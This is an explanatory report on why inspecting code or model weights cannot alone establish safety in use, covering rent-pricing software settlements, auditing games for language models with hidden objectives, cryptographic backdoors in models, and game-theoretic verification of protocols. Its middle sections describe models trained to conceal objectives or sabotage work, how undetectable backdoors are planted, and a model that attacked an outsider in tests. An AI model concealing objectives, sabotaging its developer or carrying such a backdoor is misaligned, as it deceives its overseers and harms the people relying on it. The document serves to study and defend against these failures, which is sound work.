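Regulators have so far concentrated on the data that competitors share. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022, alleging that the software let landlords collude to raise rents. The US government also sued, objecting to the use of landlords' private data to set their competitors' rents. A program could follow its specification and still give landlords information they would normally keep from each other.

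RealPage settled with the government in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the settlement as prohibiting the use of competitively sensitive information to set rents. Real Estate News (2025) reports that RealPage may not train its models on data from active leases or use geographic models narrower than a state, and that it must remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases. According to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*, some training data must be at least a year old, and RealPage must cooperate with a court-appointed monitor. The company admitted no wrongdoing.

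In October 2026 a court approved separate settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters. The defendants denied wrongdoing in those too, and the court had not decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, run by Angeion Group. The cases therefore didn't establish how much the software raised rents. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states are still pursuing their own claims.

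The federal terms make it harder for landlords to coordinate through private data, and a monitor can check compliance by inspecting the software's inputs. But the terms would not have prevented the collusion in the experiments, where programs received only their competitors' prices and their own results. A later judgment obtained by the Justice Department counts the asking rent quoted to any prospective renter as public data, and landlords' programs can still track and respond to those rents.

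Some state laws go further. In October 2025 New York barred landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several owners. A California law in force since January 2026 covers any pricing method, in any industry, that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or not. It forbids using such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone to adopt the prices the method recommends. Two shops that each write their own pricing program and never communicate would probably break neither law, even if both charge $1.92.

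## Whether safety in use can be established from the artifact alone

An inspector can't tell from a pricing program's code whether the program will lead to high prices, because prices also depend on the competitor. Cases like this suggest more generally that inspecting an artifact can't establish whether it is safe in use. This argument is valid, but it applies to fewer properties than it first appears to.

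### The argument and its premises

Let A be an artifact and E its environment, which here means everything else in the deployment, such as the users, inputs, permissions and payments. Let S(A, E) be true when A is safe in E. The premises are:

1. Whether a deployment is safe depends on both A and E.
2. The same artifact can be safe in one environment and unsafe in another. For some A, there are environments E₁ and E₂ such that S(A, E₁) is true and S(A, E₂) is false.
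3. Inspection examines only the artifact, so its result is a function I(A).

The conclusion is that no inspection result alone settles whether a deployment is safe.

The lending contract that an attacker could drain by pushing up a pool's price provides such a pair of environments. With $1,000,000 in the pool, the same code is safe from that attack if the contract holds $300,000 (E₁) but not if it holds $400,000 (E₂).

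Now suppose an inspector had a rule g that turned inspection results into correct verdicts on every deployment. Then:

g(I(A)) = S(A, E₁) = true, and g(I(A)) = S(A, E₂) = false

A function can't have two values for the same input, so no such rule exists. More thorough inspection wouldn't help, because the proof holds whatever I(A) contains, even the whole source code and every theorem that follows from it.

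The proof needs only the second and third premises, since the first follows from the second. It also allows inspection to provide evidence. For example, an inspector who learns that the contract averages its price over 30 minutes can conclude that fewer environments are dangerous, even without knowing which environment the contract is in.

### Guarantees that hold in every environment

For some properties, there is no such pair of environments. Anthropic and Theorem's no-crash proofs, for example, hold within their size limit whoever supplies the file and whatever that person would gain from a crash. Containment verification likewise limits an agent's actions whatever the model requests. Let Q be a property of this kind and 𝓔 the set of environments that the proof allows. Then:

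for every E in 𝓔, Q(A, E) is true

The set 𝓔 excludes some environments, such as those with a faulty processor. But within 𝓔, the guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

To infer safety from Q, an inspector has to know which harms Q prevents. Safety in use is the absence of many different harms, and a proof can rule out one of them in every environment while leaving the others possible. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however intelligent the model inside it is. That limit holds in every environment, but whether the system is harmless depends on what its outputs are used for. A factory that used the same two outputs to open and close a valve could injure someone.

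Inspection can also show that an artifact is unsafe in every realistic environment. The original flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Sensors fail at every airline, so an engineer who understood the design could have judged the software unsafe without knowing who would fly the aircraft.

Incentive failures and input-control failures always involve a pair of environments, one in which the artifact causes the harm and one in which the same artifact does not. For an incentive failure, the second environment has different payoffs. For an input-control failure, a different party controls the input. The argument therefore applies to both kinds of failure by definition, whereas inspection can still catch many bugs.

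### Searching for hidden objectives

A model's weights can contain evidence about the environment that produced them, so an inspector might learn about a developer's incentives from the model alone. If the developer rewarded flattery, for example, the weights may contain evidence of that. This complicates the argument, because two environments that would have produced different weights can't form a pair with the same artifact.

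Researchers measure how well this works through auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and auditors try to find it. In a game that Marks and colleagues described in March 2025, the model had learned to do whatever it predicted would score highly with the software that rates answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also reports. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

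Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers have since used AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another program combined the findings of many agents. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Interpretability and a search of the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

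Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to disclose it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool given to the agent in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
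|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with another model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Reports from an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that examined or changed the models' internal activity helped mainly with the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread, so a more capable agent might do better.

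An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds a share r of them and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that a model has a hidden objective is:

0.1(1 − r) / (0.1(1 − r) + 0.9)

If r is 58%, the chance falls from 10% to 4.5%. The average success rate on the hardest models in the study was 22.2%, which lowers the chance only to 8.0%.

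Auditors may do better with a model that does not try to hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to conceal it. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly separated them from two harmless models within two hours. The agent alone flagged only one of the three, because it lost evidence from individual conversations when it summarised about 2,100 of them. The models mainly sabotaged work related to Anthropic, so the audit also required tasks that resembled the company's own, and therefore some knowledge of the models' environment.

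These games test whether auditors can find what training has put into the weights, but not whether they can find incentives that exist only in the deployment. An auditor might discover that a model readily follows an instruction to favour a sponsor's flights, but not that a travel website will add that instruction next week.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Even something in the weights may be impossible to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps its secret key. It can then sell rejected applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

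Let h be the model that honest training would produce and h̃ the model with the backdoor. Each gives the answer 1 for "approve" or −1 for "refuse". Anyone with the key can turn an application x into a very similar application x′ such that:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h without the key. An efficient algorithm is, roughly, one whose running time stays manageable as the problem gets larger.

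Goldwasser and colleagues prove two kinds of result. The first applies when the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. The company can add a backdoor to any model by making it respond to a digital signature hidden in the application's details. Without forging a signature, the bank can't find any application on which the altered model differs from the original.

The second kind of result is stronger because it holds even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. However, it covers only certain simple models whose training starts from random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but chooses starting numbers that only look random. For one type of model, telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular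 grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the other type, the result depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a large random network.

Nobody has proved these assumptions, though cryptographers have studied closely related ones for years. The models are also far simpler than modern AI systems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that both have only one hidden layer (one stage of computation between input and output). In the construction based on lattices, someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the company can. Others have extended the 2022 results to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider their method far from practical.

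Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works in deeper networks, provided that the first layer is random and fixed and that later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The trainer has a secret list of numbers, z. Adding z to any input x changes the input considerably but hardly changes the model's output M:

M(x + z) ≈ M(x)

A backdoor could let the trainer make a system treat two different things as nearly the same. If the first layer compresses its input enough, models with and without the backdoor are almost equally likely to have any given weights. Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector could therefore hardly tell how the trainer had produced a model.

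Honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. A dishonest trainer can find them by using z. The same weights can therefore be safe if the trainer was honest and unsafe if the trainer knows z and wants to use it. These two cases are another pair of environments for the second premise, and they differ in what someone outside the model knows.

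*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) finds limits to what attackers can hide when a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on its training examples. Training a model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples is a way of learning the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could recover it by the same procedure. If the trigger is too hard to learn, poisoning can't install it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. But the defender first needs examples that set off the backdoor, which an inspector usually lacks, and the theorem covers recovering the trigger, not detecting that one exists. It also doesn't apply to the 2022 backdoors, which an attacker plants through the random numbers or directly in the model.

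Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands without being able to see the germs. It gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of questions. To find x + y, a user can choose a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two answers, which cancels out u. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, even if the program gets x + y itself wrong.

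The same idea can protect a prediction model if the true answers follow a suitable pattern, such as being close to a linear function of the inputs. That is an assumption about the world, so the bank would need evidence that loan repayments fit it. The defence does not involve examining the weights. Defences of this general kind also have limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) concludes that, when computing power is limited, defending against a backdoor is easier than learning the correct function from scratch, but impossible for types of model complex enough for their workings to be disguised.

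### Whether AI safety is a property of the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) applies a similar argument to the misuse of language models. One of its examples is a phishing email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. The email is ordinary, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A marketing company and a criminal could make the same request, so a model that refuses the criminal must also refuse the company. Better training can't solve this, because the model lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

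Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where the attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links, for example, can check what the model couldn't. They also argue that developers have little reason to investigate some misuse thoroughly. A developer can retrain a model that gives dangerous answers, but if it builds a complete hacking system to see what the model makes possible, it may discover a danger it can't fix and have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want independent groups to lead such tests.

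The essay makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. It also accepts exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that AI safety is sometimes a model property. On this view, some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or in how people use it. Choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement, and a general rule against either is unhelpful.

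The AISI tests after the Mythos 5 incident support O'Keefe. In identical scenarios, Mythos 5 usually attacked an outsider and some other models never did. The difference therefore came from the models, although some of them may have recognised the test. Nobody had asked the models to attack an outsider, so this was not the kind of misuse in Narayanan and Kapoor's example.

A developer can also make a model less able to do harm. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that hard limits on what a model may do should be a separate goal from alignment, which often depends on context and preferences. These limits include restrictions on training data, changes to the weights and controls on the surrounding system. A model that never learned how to make a particular poison is less useful to a poisoner, whatever reason they give for asking. Someone could still teach it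 the method through further training or give it the instructions. But a developer that publishes the weights loses control of the system around the model, and measures inside the model may be the only ones left.

The two positions are compatible if Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing that a good model is not enough for safety, and O'Keefe is arguing that the model is a reasonable place to improve it. They still disagree about how often changing the model is worthwhile, which depends largely on how much of the context the model has access to. An agent that writes an email and also builds the web page it links to can examine both, though a criminal could give each task to a different agent.

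Developers can also supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who users are, for instance by verifying that they belong to a particular institution. When a system infers context from the request, users can easily deceive it by inventing a story. A verified identity is harder to fake. The system would then receive different inputs from the marketing company and the criminal, but the evidence that distinguishes them would come from outside the model.

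### The same model with different instructions

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, extend the argument from misuse to ordinary use. They describe a deployed system as:

behaviour = f(model, scaffolding, context)

Scaffolding is what the operator builds around the model, such as its instructions, memory and tools. Context includes the users, their tasks and any human oversight. Suppose two medical services use the same model. One sends it a question about combining two drugs and returns the first answer. The other has the model collect details of the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. The services can behave differently, but a test of the model alone would give both the same result.

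Two outside coders scored 16 existing benchmarks from 0 to 2 on their coverage of eight aspects of how a system works with its users. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it. Only τ-bench received even partial credit for measuring whether the user can influence how the model reaches an answer. Basing a benchmark on real conversations didn't guarantee wider coverage. Chatbot Arena, which lets people chat with models and compare them, received partial credit on four aspects, while Arena-Hard, which reuses a selection of its prompts, received partial credit on only one.

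The coders agreed on almost all of the scores, but the eight aspects come from particular research on how people use software. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that other criteria would reveal other gaps. The audit shows what the benchmarks leave out, but it doesn't measure how well their scores predict safety in use.

A small experiment tested whether the missing information matters. Three models answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out important details. Coders who did not know which instructions the model had received scored how well each answer helped the user check it, from 0 to 2. The table gives the average scores for the 12 incomplete questions.

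| Model | No added instructions | Ask for missing details first | Propose a plan first | Help the user check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last instructions gave Claude the highest possible score on every question and made no difference to GPT-4o's average. Llama did best with no added instructions. Each average covers only 12 answers, so small differences mean little, and GPT-4o was already an old model. The last instructions also specified much of what the coders looked for, such as stated assumptions and ways to verify the answer, so the experiment partly measured how well each model follows instructions. The experiment involved no real users, so it doesn't show that anyone would have made a safer decision.

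Claude's scores support Vishwarupe and colleagues' main claim, because the same weights behaved very differently under different instructions. But the comparison with GPT-4o shows that the scaffolding isn't enough to establish safety either. A hospital that chose instructions because they worked with Claude might gain nothing from them after switching to GPT-4o.

Evaluators could learn much more by testing each model with many kinds of scaffolding before release. They might find, for example, that a model states its assumptions whenever the operator asks it to. Like a proof, this finding holds only if its condition is met, so someone still has to check whether the operator has asked the model to state its assumptions.

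## Proofs that include the participants' incentives

The argument that no inspection result settles a deployment's safety relies on the premise that inspection examines only the artifact. An engineer can reject that premise and also model who takes part, what each participant can do, and what each stands to gain or lose. The engineer can then state a theorem that participants don't gain from misconduct. If engineers can prove such theorems, verification can cover incentives, and a change in the payoffs is another input to the calculation.

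A model of this kind is a game in the mathematical sense. It has players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. A strategy is a player's complete plan of what to do in every situation. Write σ for a list of strategies, one for each player, and payᵢ(σ) for what player i receives when everyone follows the list. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, define σ as a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every other strategy σ′ᵢ that i could choose:

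payᵢ(σ) ≥ payᵢ(σ with i's strategy replaced by σ′ᵢ)

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. In the race between two AI developers, the only equilibrium is for both to release early, although both would do better if both waited. A designer therefore wants rules that are incentive compatible, which means that each participant does best by acting as the designer intended.

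### A signer with a bond

KelpDAO's bridge released tokens whenever one verifier signed a message. Suppose that a similar bridge makes its signer deposit a bond, B, which a contract confiscates if anyone proves that the signer approved a false message. A false message brings the signer a prize, G. The chance of detection is p, and a signer who is caught loses the bond but keeps the prize, because thieves move stolen tokens quickly. If honesty counts as zero, cheating brings an average of G − pB, so honesty is at least as good when:

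pB ≥ G

With a bond of $10 million and a 90% chance of detection, the signer has no reason to cheat for a prize of up to $9 million. Cheating for a prize of $8 million would lose the signer $1 million on average.

The contract can enforce part of this condition by holding the bond and blocking the release of more than $8 million until other people have had time to check the messages. A proof about the code could cover both rules, but not the chance of detection, which depends on whether anyone checks the messages.

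### CheckMate

Real protocols have many more moves than this, and a designer can easily overlook one. CheckMate is a program that checks them all. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) describes how it decides whether a protocol is secure in two senses. Byzantine fault tolerance means a player who follows the protocol can't be harmed, whatever the others do. Incentive compatibility means the intended behaviour is the most profitable.

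The bridge with one signer can pass the second test but fail the first, because a signer willing to lose money can still steal the depositors' money.

The user gives CheckMate a file containing the game as a tree. Each branching point lists the player whose turn it is and the available actions, and each end point lists everyone's payoff. Payoffs can be symbols such as B and G, so a single run can cover every amount that meets the stated conditions. The user also marks the honest course of play. CheckMate then works as follows:

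1. It represents each action by a variable that is true if the player takes that action. It builds a formula that can be satisfied only if the honest course has the property under test for all the permitted payoffs.
2. It passes the formula to Z3, a program that decides whether formulas of logic and arithmetic can be satisfied.
3. If the answer depends on a comparison that the user left open, such as whether pB is at least G, it splits the problem into two cases and tries each.
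4. It answers yes or no for each property. On request, it also describes an attack, or finds the weakest extra condition under which the protocol would pass.

For the single signer's incentives, that extra condition would be pB ≥ G.

CheckMate divides incentive compatibility into two properties. Practicality means no player gains by deviating from honest behavior when everyone acts selfishly, and collusion resilience means no group gains by deviating together.

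Rain and colleagues tried CheckMate on 15 games, five of which describe blockchain protocols. Some of those five describe steps in the Lightning Network, which lets people exchange bitcoin without recording every payment on the blockchain. The table shows how long CheckMate took to test all the properties of five of the 15 games.

| Game | Players | Points in the tree | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
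| Closing a payment channel | 2 | 221 | 0.34 |
| Routing a payment | 3 | 21,688 | 6.83 |
| Unlocking a routed payment | 5 | 36,113 | 10.85 |
| Tic-tac-toe without symmetrical positions | 2 | 58,748 | 107.84 |
| Tic-tac-toe in full | 2 | 549,946 | no answer within an hour |

The last game was deliberately made larger than necessary to show the program's limits. But game trees grow so quickly that a protocol with three choices at each of 20 turns has about 3.5 billion endings.

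The protocol for unlocking a payment is vulnerable to the known Wormhole attack, in which two colluding intermediaries bypass an honest one between them and keep its fee. CheckMate also showed that no restriction on the amounts would make the protocol secure, so its designers would have to change its structure. A programmer could not have found this weakness by comparing the code with the protocol's description, because the weakness was in the protocol itself.

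A person writes the tree, so it may differ from the program that people use. *Quantitative Analysis of Smart Contracts* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and Velner, 2018) narrows this gap by translating programs into games automatically. The method then computes the average payoff that a participant can secure against hostile opponents. A fair lottery, for example, should have an average payoff of zero, so any other result indicates a bug. In a badly designed game of rock-paper-scissors, the second player can see the first player's move before choosing, and the computed payoffs would reveal this advantage. The method can handle games with up to 10²³ states by grouping similar states. But the programs must be in a simplified language without loops, and the method analyses only one contract at a time.

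### Clockwork Finance

Many attacks on financial contracts need several contracts at once, as the attack on the lender and its price pool did. *Clockwork Finance* (2021) introduces a framework for analysing contracts in combination. It doesn't model several players with competing plans. It computes the most that one participant can take, usually the miner or validator who chooses the order of transactions. Write s for the current state of the blockchain and b for a sequence of transactions that this participant could arrange. In simplified form, the extractable value is:

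EV(s) = the largest value, over all b, of (participant's balance after b − balance before b)

The analysis has four steps:

1. An analyst writes a model of each contract, or reuses an existing one, in K, a framework for defining exactly how programs run.
2. The analyst supplies the current balances, the transactions waiting in the queue, and those the participant could add.
3. The software explores the possible sequences and calculates the profit from each.
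4. The analyst replays the profitable sequences on the real contracts. The models deliberately permit some behaviour that the contracts don't, so that the search misses nothing, and the replay removes the resulting false alarms.

The search returns either a profitable sequence or a proof that nobody in that position can extract more than a certain amount. In the lending contract example, it could find the $500,000 profit without anyone describing the attack beforehand.

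*Clockwork Finance* covers four widely used protocols that together held $24 billion in March 2022: two versions of the exchange Uniswap, its competitor SushiSwap, and the lender MakerDAO. On records of real transactions, the framework found an average of $56 million a month in extractable value and rediscovered the main kinds of attack used in practice. The possible profit was often more than 100 times the standard reward for producing a block, and a large enough profit can give miners a reason to rewrite the blockchain's recent history.

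Running a contract's model takes about as long as running the contract, apart from a constant overhead. Most of the computation comes from the number of possible transaction sequences. Ten transactions can run in about 3.6 million different orders, and 20 in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so the search is exhaustive only with enough computing power. A bound applies only to the contracts, balances and transactions in the model, so an analyst has to recompute it when someone launches another contract that interacts with those in the model.

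### Rational verification

A game tree has to end, but a server or a trading program may run indefinitely. Model checking, a common form of formal verification, can handle such systems by examining every possible run of a model. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* that some of these runs require agents to act against their own interests. Rational verification therefore checks only the runs that can result from a Nash equilibrium.

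EVE is a tool that checks claims about how agents behave when each pursues its own goal. The user gives it a model of the agents, a goal for each one and a claim to check. The goals and the claim are written in linear temporal logic, which can express statements about time such as "every request eventually gets an answer". EVE reports whether the claim holds in some equilibrium or in every one, and it can also produce the agents' strategies.

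The difference between "some" and "every" matters. Suppose the bridge now requires two signatures on each message. Each signer has a $10 million bond, and a false signature has a 90% chance of detection. A false message brings in $30 million, which the two signers share. The table gives their average payoffs in millions of dollars, with the first signer's listed first.

| | Second signer is honest | Second signer cheats |
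|---|---|---|
| First signer is honest | 0, 0 | 0, −9 |
| First signer cheats | −9, 0 | 6, 6 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both signers to be honest, because a signer who cheats alone gets no prize and loses $9 million on average. But it is also an equilibrium for both to cheat, so the claim that no false message gets through holds only in the first equilibrium. A proof of the "some" version would be correct, but it would not show which equilibrium the signers will choose. To make joint cheating unprofitable, the bridge would have to cap the prize at $18 million or require larger bonds.

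The search for an equilibrium relies on punishment. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Choose which agents will achieve their goals and which will not.
2. For each agent that will not, find every situation from which the others, acting together, can keep it from its goal.
3. Look for a run that satisfies the claim and in which a disappointed agent that changed its action would always land in one of those situations.

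Changing course gains such an agent nothing, so the run is the outcome of an equilibrium.

This takes far more computation than ordinary model checking. For goals in linear temporal logic, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential, so it can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n. That is about 4 billion when n is 5 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ when n is 6. No algorithm can avoid this growth in general.

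Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) consider simpler goals and claims, of the form "if these events keep happening, then those events keep happening". With a fixed number of agents, the running time is then polynomial, so it grows much more slowly. If agents instead want a high average payoff, which is closer to how money works, the problem is NP-complete even with simple claims, and no known algorithm is fast in every case. If there are more than two agents and they can't observe everything that happens, no algorithm can solve the general problem. Businesses are usually in that position, since they rarely see everything their competitors do.

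### A bribe that the model leaves out

Return to the bridge with one signer, a $10 million bond and an $8 million prize. Someone who would profit from a false message offers the signer $2 million to approve it. The signer's average gain from cheating is now:

8 + 2 − 9 = $1 million

The bridge is no longer safe, even though its code and the bond haven't changed. The proof of honesty is still valid, but it applies only to a game without bribes.

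The signer can also profit from cheating without a briber. Before signing the false message, the signer borrows some of the bridge's tokens and sells them for $5 million. The theft pushes the token's price down by 60%, and the signer buys the same number back for $2 million and returns them. This bet earns $3 million, which raises the average gain from cheating to $2 million. The signer can place it on an exchange that has no connection with the bridge.

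An engineer who thinks of such cases can add them to the model. Let X be whatever the signer gains outside the bridge by cheating. The condition for honesty becomes:

pB ≥ G + X

This is still useful because it shows that the bridge can withstand outside gains of up to pB − G, or $1 million. Doubling the bond would raise that margin to $10 million. But the bridge's rules don't limit X. Chatterjee and colleagues mention earlier proposals for contracts that reward miners for breaking the rules, and a bribe could work the same way. The contract would pay automatically, so the briber and the signer wouldn't have to trust each other. A briber who reads the proof also learns how much to offer.

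A proof's model of incentives can also include the wrong players. The hackers who robbed KelpDAO altered the servers that LayerZero's verifier read from. A larger bond would not have deterred them, because LayerZero would have lost it. In the model, the signer would have been the one deciding whether to cheat, but the hackers made that decision and had nothing at stake.

Coalitions are hard to identify from inside the system. A proof may treat two signers as independent when one person controls both under different names. Similarly, several accounts that pressured XZ Utils' maintainer were probably part of one operation. A test for collusion gives some protection if the analyst includes the right groups and counts everything they can gain together.

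The condition pB ≥ G also assumes that the signer cares only about average gain. A signer who is deeply in debt may take a gamble that loses on average, and a hostile government may accept a loss to cause damage. Byzantine fault tolerance covers both because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but it is harder to achieve. AI agents can depart from the assumption in less obvious ways. Language models that set prices sometimes failed to find a price cut that would have earned them more, so a theorem about profit-seekers would not have predicted their behaviour.

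A proof can therefore usefully include incentives. In the notation E ⇒ S, the theorem now covers misconduct that it used to ignore, but the assumptions in E must also include the players, their payoffs, their possible coalitions and how they choose. Some of these assumptions are easy to establish for a contract that holds the bonds itself, but establishing them may be impossible when a bribe is offered in private.

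### Guaranteed Safe AI

A far more ambitious proposal would include the relevant parts of the whole world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

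The guarantee can be a probability. If W is the world model and ε is a small number, the verifier might prove:

probability, according to W, that the system violates the specification ≤ ε

People's incentives would enter through W, which would have to describe how they respond to the system.

Andrew Dickson doubts that useful guarantees of this kind are possible soon. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any model of the physical world is only an approximation. For example, engineers verified that the Perseverance lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but their proof didn't cover the landing on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

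Dickson also considers the most worrying threats too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, an engineer might have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the body's initial state, and mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. To model a chatbot's effects, engineers would have to predict what people will do with each answer.

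Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He added that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that each engineering discipline has its own formal models and rules for designing safe systems.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing tool Hypothesis, raised an objection similar to Dickson's in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. An earlier paper by Omohundro and Max Tegmark proposed safety proofs for machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, which would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that nobody would have to prove that, because a biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences and engineers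 would prove only that the machine can't make anything else.

The reply is convincing about the machine, because it replaces an impossible simulation with a check that resembles the containment proofs for AI agents. But the board now judges what is harmful, and its members can make mistakes or take bribes. A scientist with a new sequence also has to wait for approval. The proof guarantees only that the machine follows the list, so people still need other grounds for trusting the list. It is hard to see what an equivalent list would contain for a chatbot.

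Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help with modelling and specification. Dickson also forecast that major AI support against significant threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. That forecast has already proved too pessimistic for attacks on software, since Claude's no-crash proofs for 123 libraries appeared roughly two years later. But those proofs needed models of a processor and an operating environment, which people had designed and documented, so they are little evidence that anyone can model viruses or voters.

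Dickson also objects that it is hard to check whether a product matches its proof. A buyer of a verified machine can't easily tell whether its circuits are the ones in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. Dickson therefore expects any guarantee about a physical system to require continuous and intensive inspections as well as a proof.

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks many papers overstate what it can do. He also objects that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. Omohundro accepts that this is probably true of today's large models. In his design, the model can run any computation, but it has to submit a proof with each proposed action. A simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof without examining the weights, and blocks the action unless the proof is valid.

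Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the world model is harder to answer. He argues that a proof relative to W replaces one problem with another, because someone then has to show that W matches reality well enough. He would prefer people to spend that time listing the dangers directly and asking whether each is likely. The proof can still be progress, since a written assumption is easier to check or monitor than an unspoken one. The bonded signer's proof at least shows how large a bribe the bridge can withstand. But the objection is especially strong for incentives, because people can change their behaviour in response to the model itself.

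Hatfield-Dodds also rejects the idea that verified software could replace general AI systems. He argues that ordinary programs can't match machine learning at what it does best, and that an AI tool that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask it for the best next action, carry out the answer automatically, and repeat.

Omohundro, by contrast, argues that if powerful future AI systems will find and exploit every weakness, a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. Recent experience supports this for software, where AI agents have found hundreds of bugs that years of testing missed. Their ability to find such bugs makes proof more necessary, but a proof is still insufficient where the world model is wrong.

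Some current work has narrower aims. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and notes that it can't eliminate every risk. Dalrymple originally led the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research agency. The programme now funds teams that use AI to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of these projects, Keystone, which aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A fault in that software could stop the service or leak one customer's data to another whose requests run on the same chip. People designed everything the software interacts with directly, so engineers can model its surroundings much more completely than they can model a briber or a virus.

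## Which assurances need evidence from outside the artifact

Some assurances depend on things that nobody can learn from the code or the weights, such as whether someone has offered a bribe or whether a manager ignores warnings. The table lists eight assurances that a buyer, user or regulator might want, what inspection contributes to each, and what else each requires.

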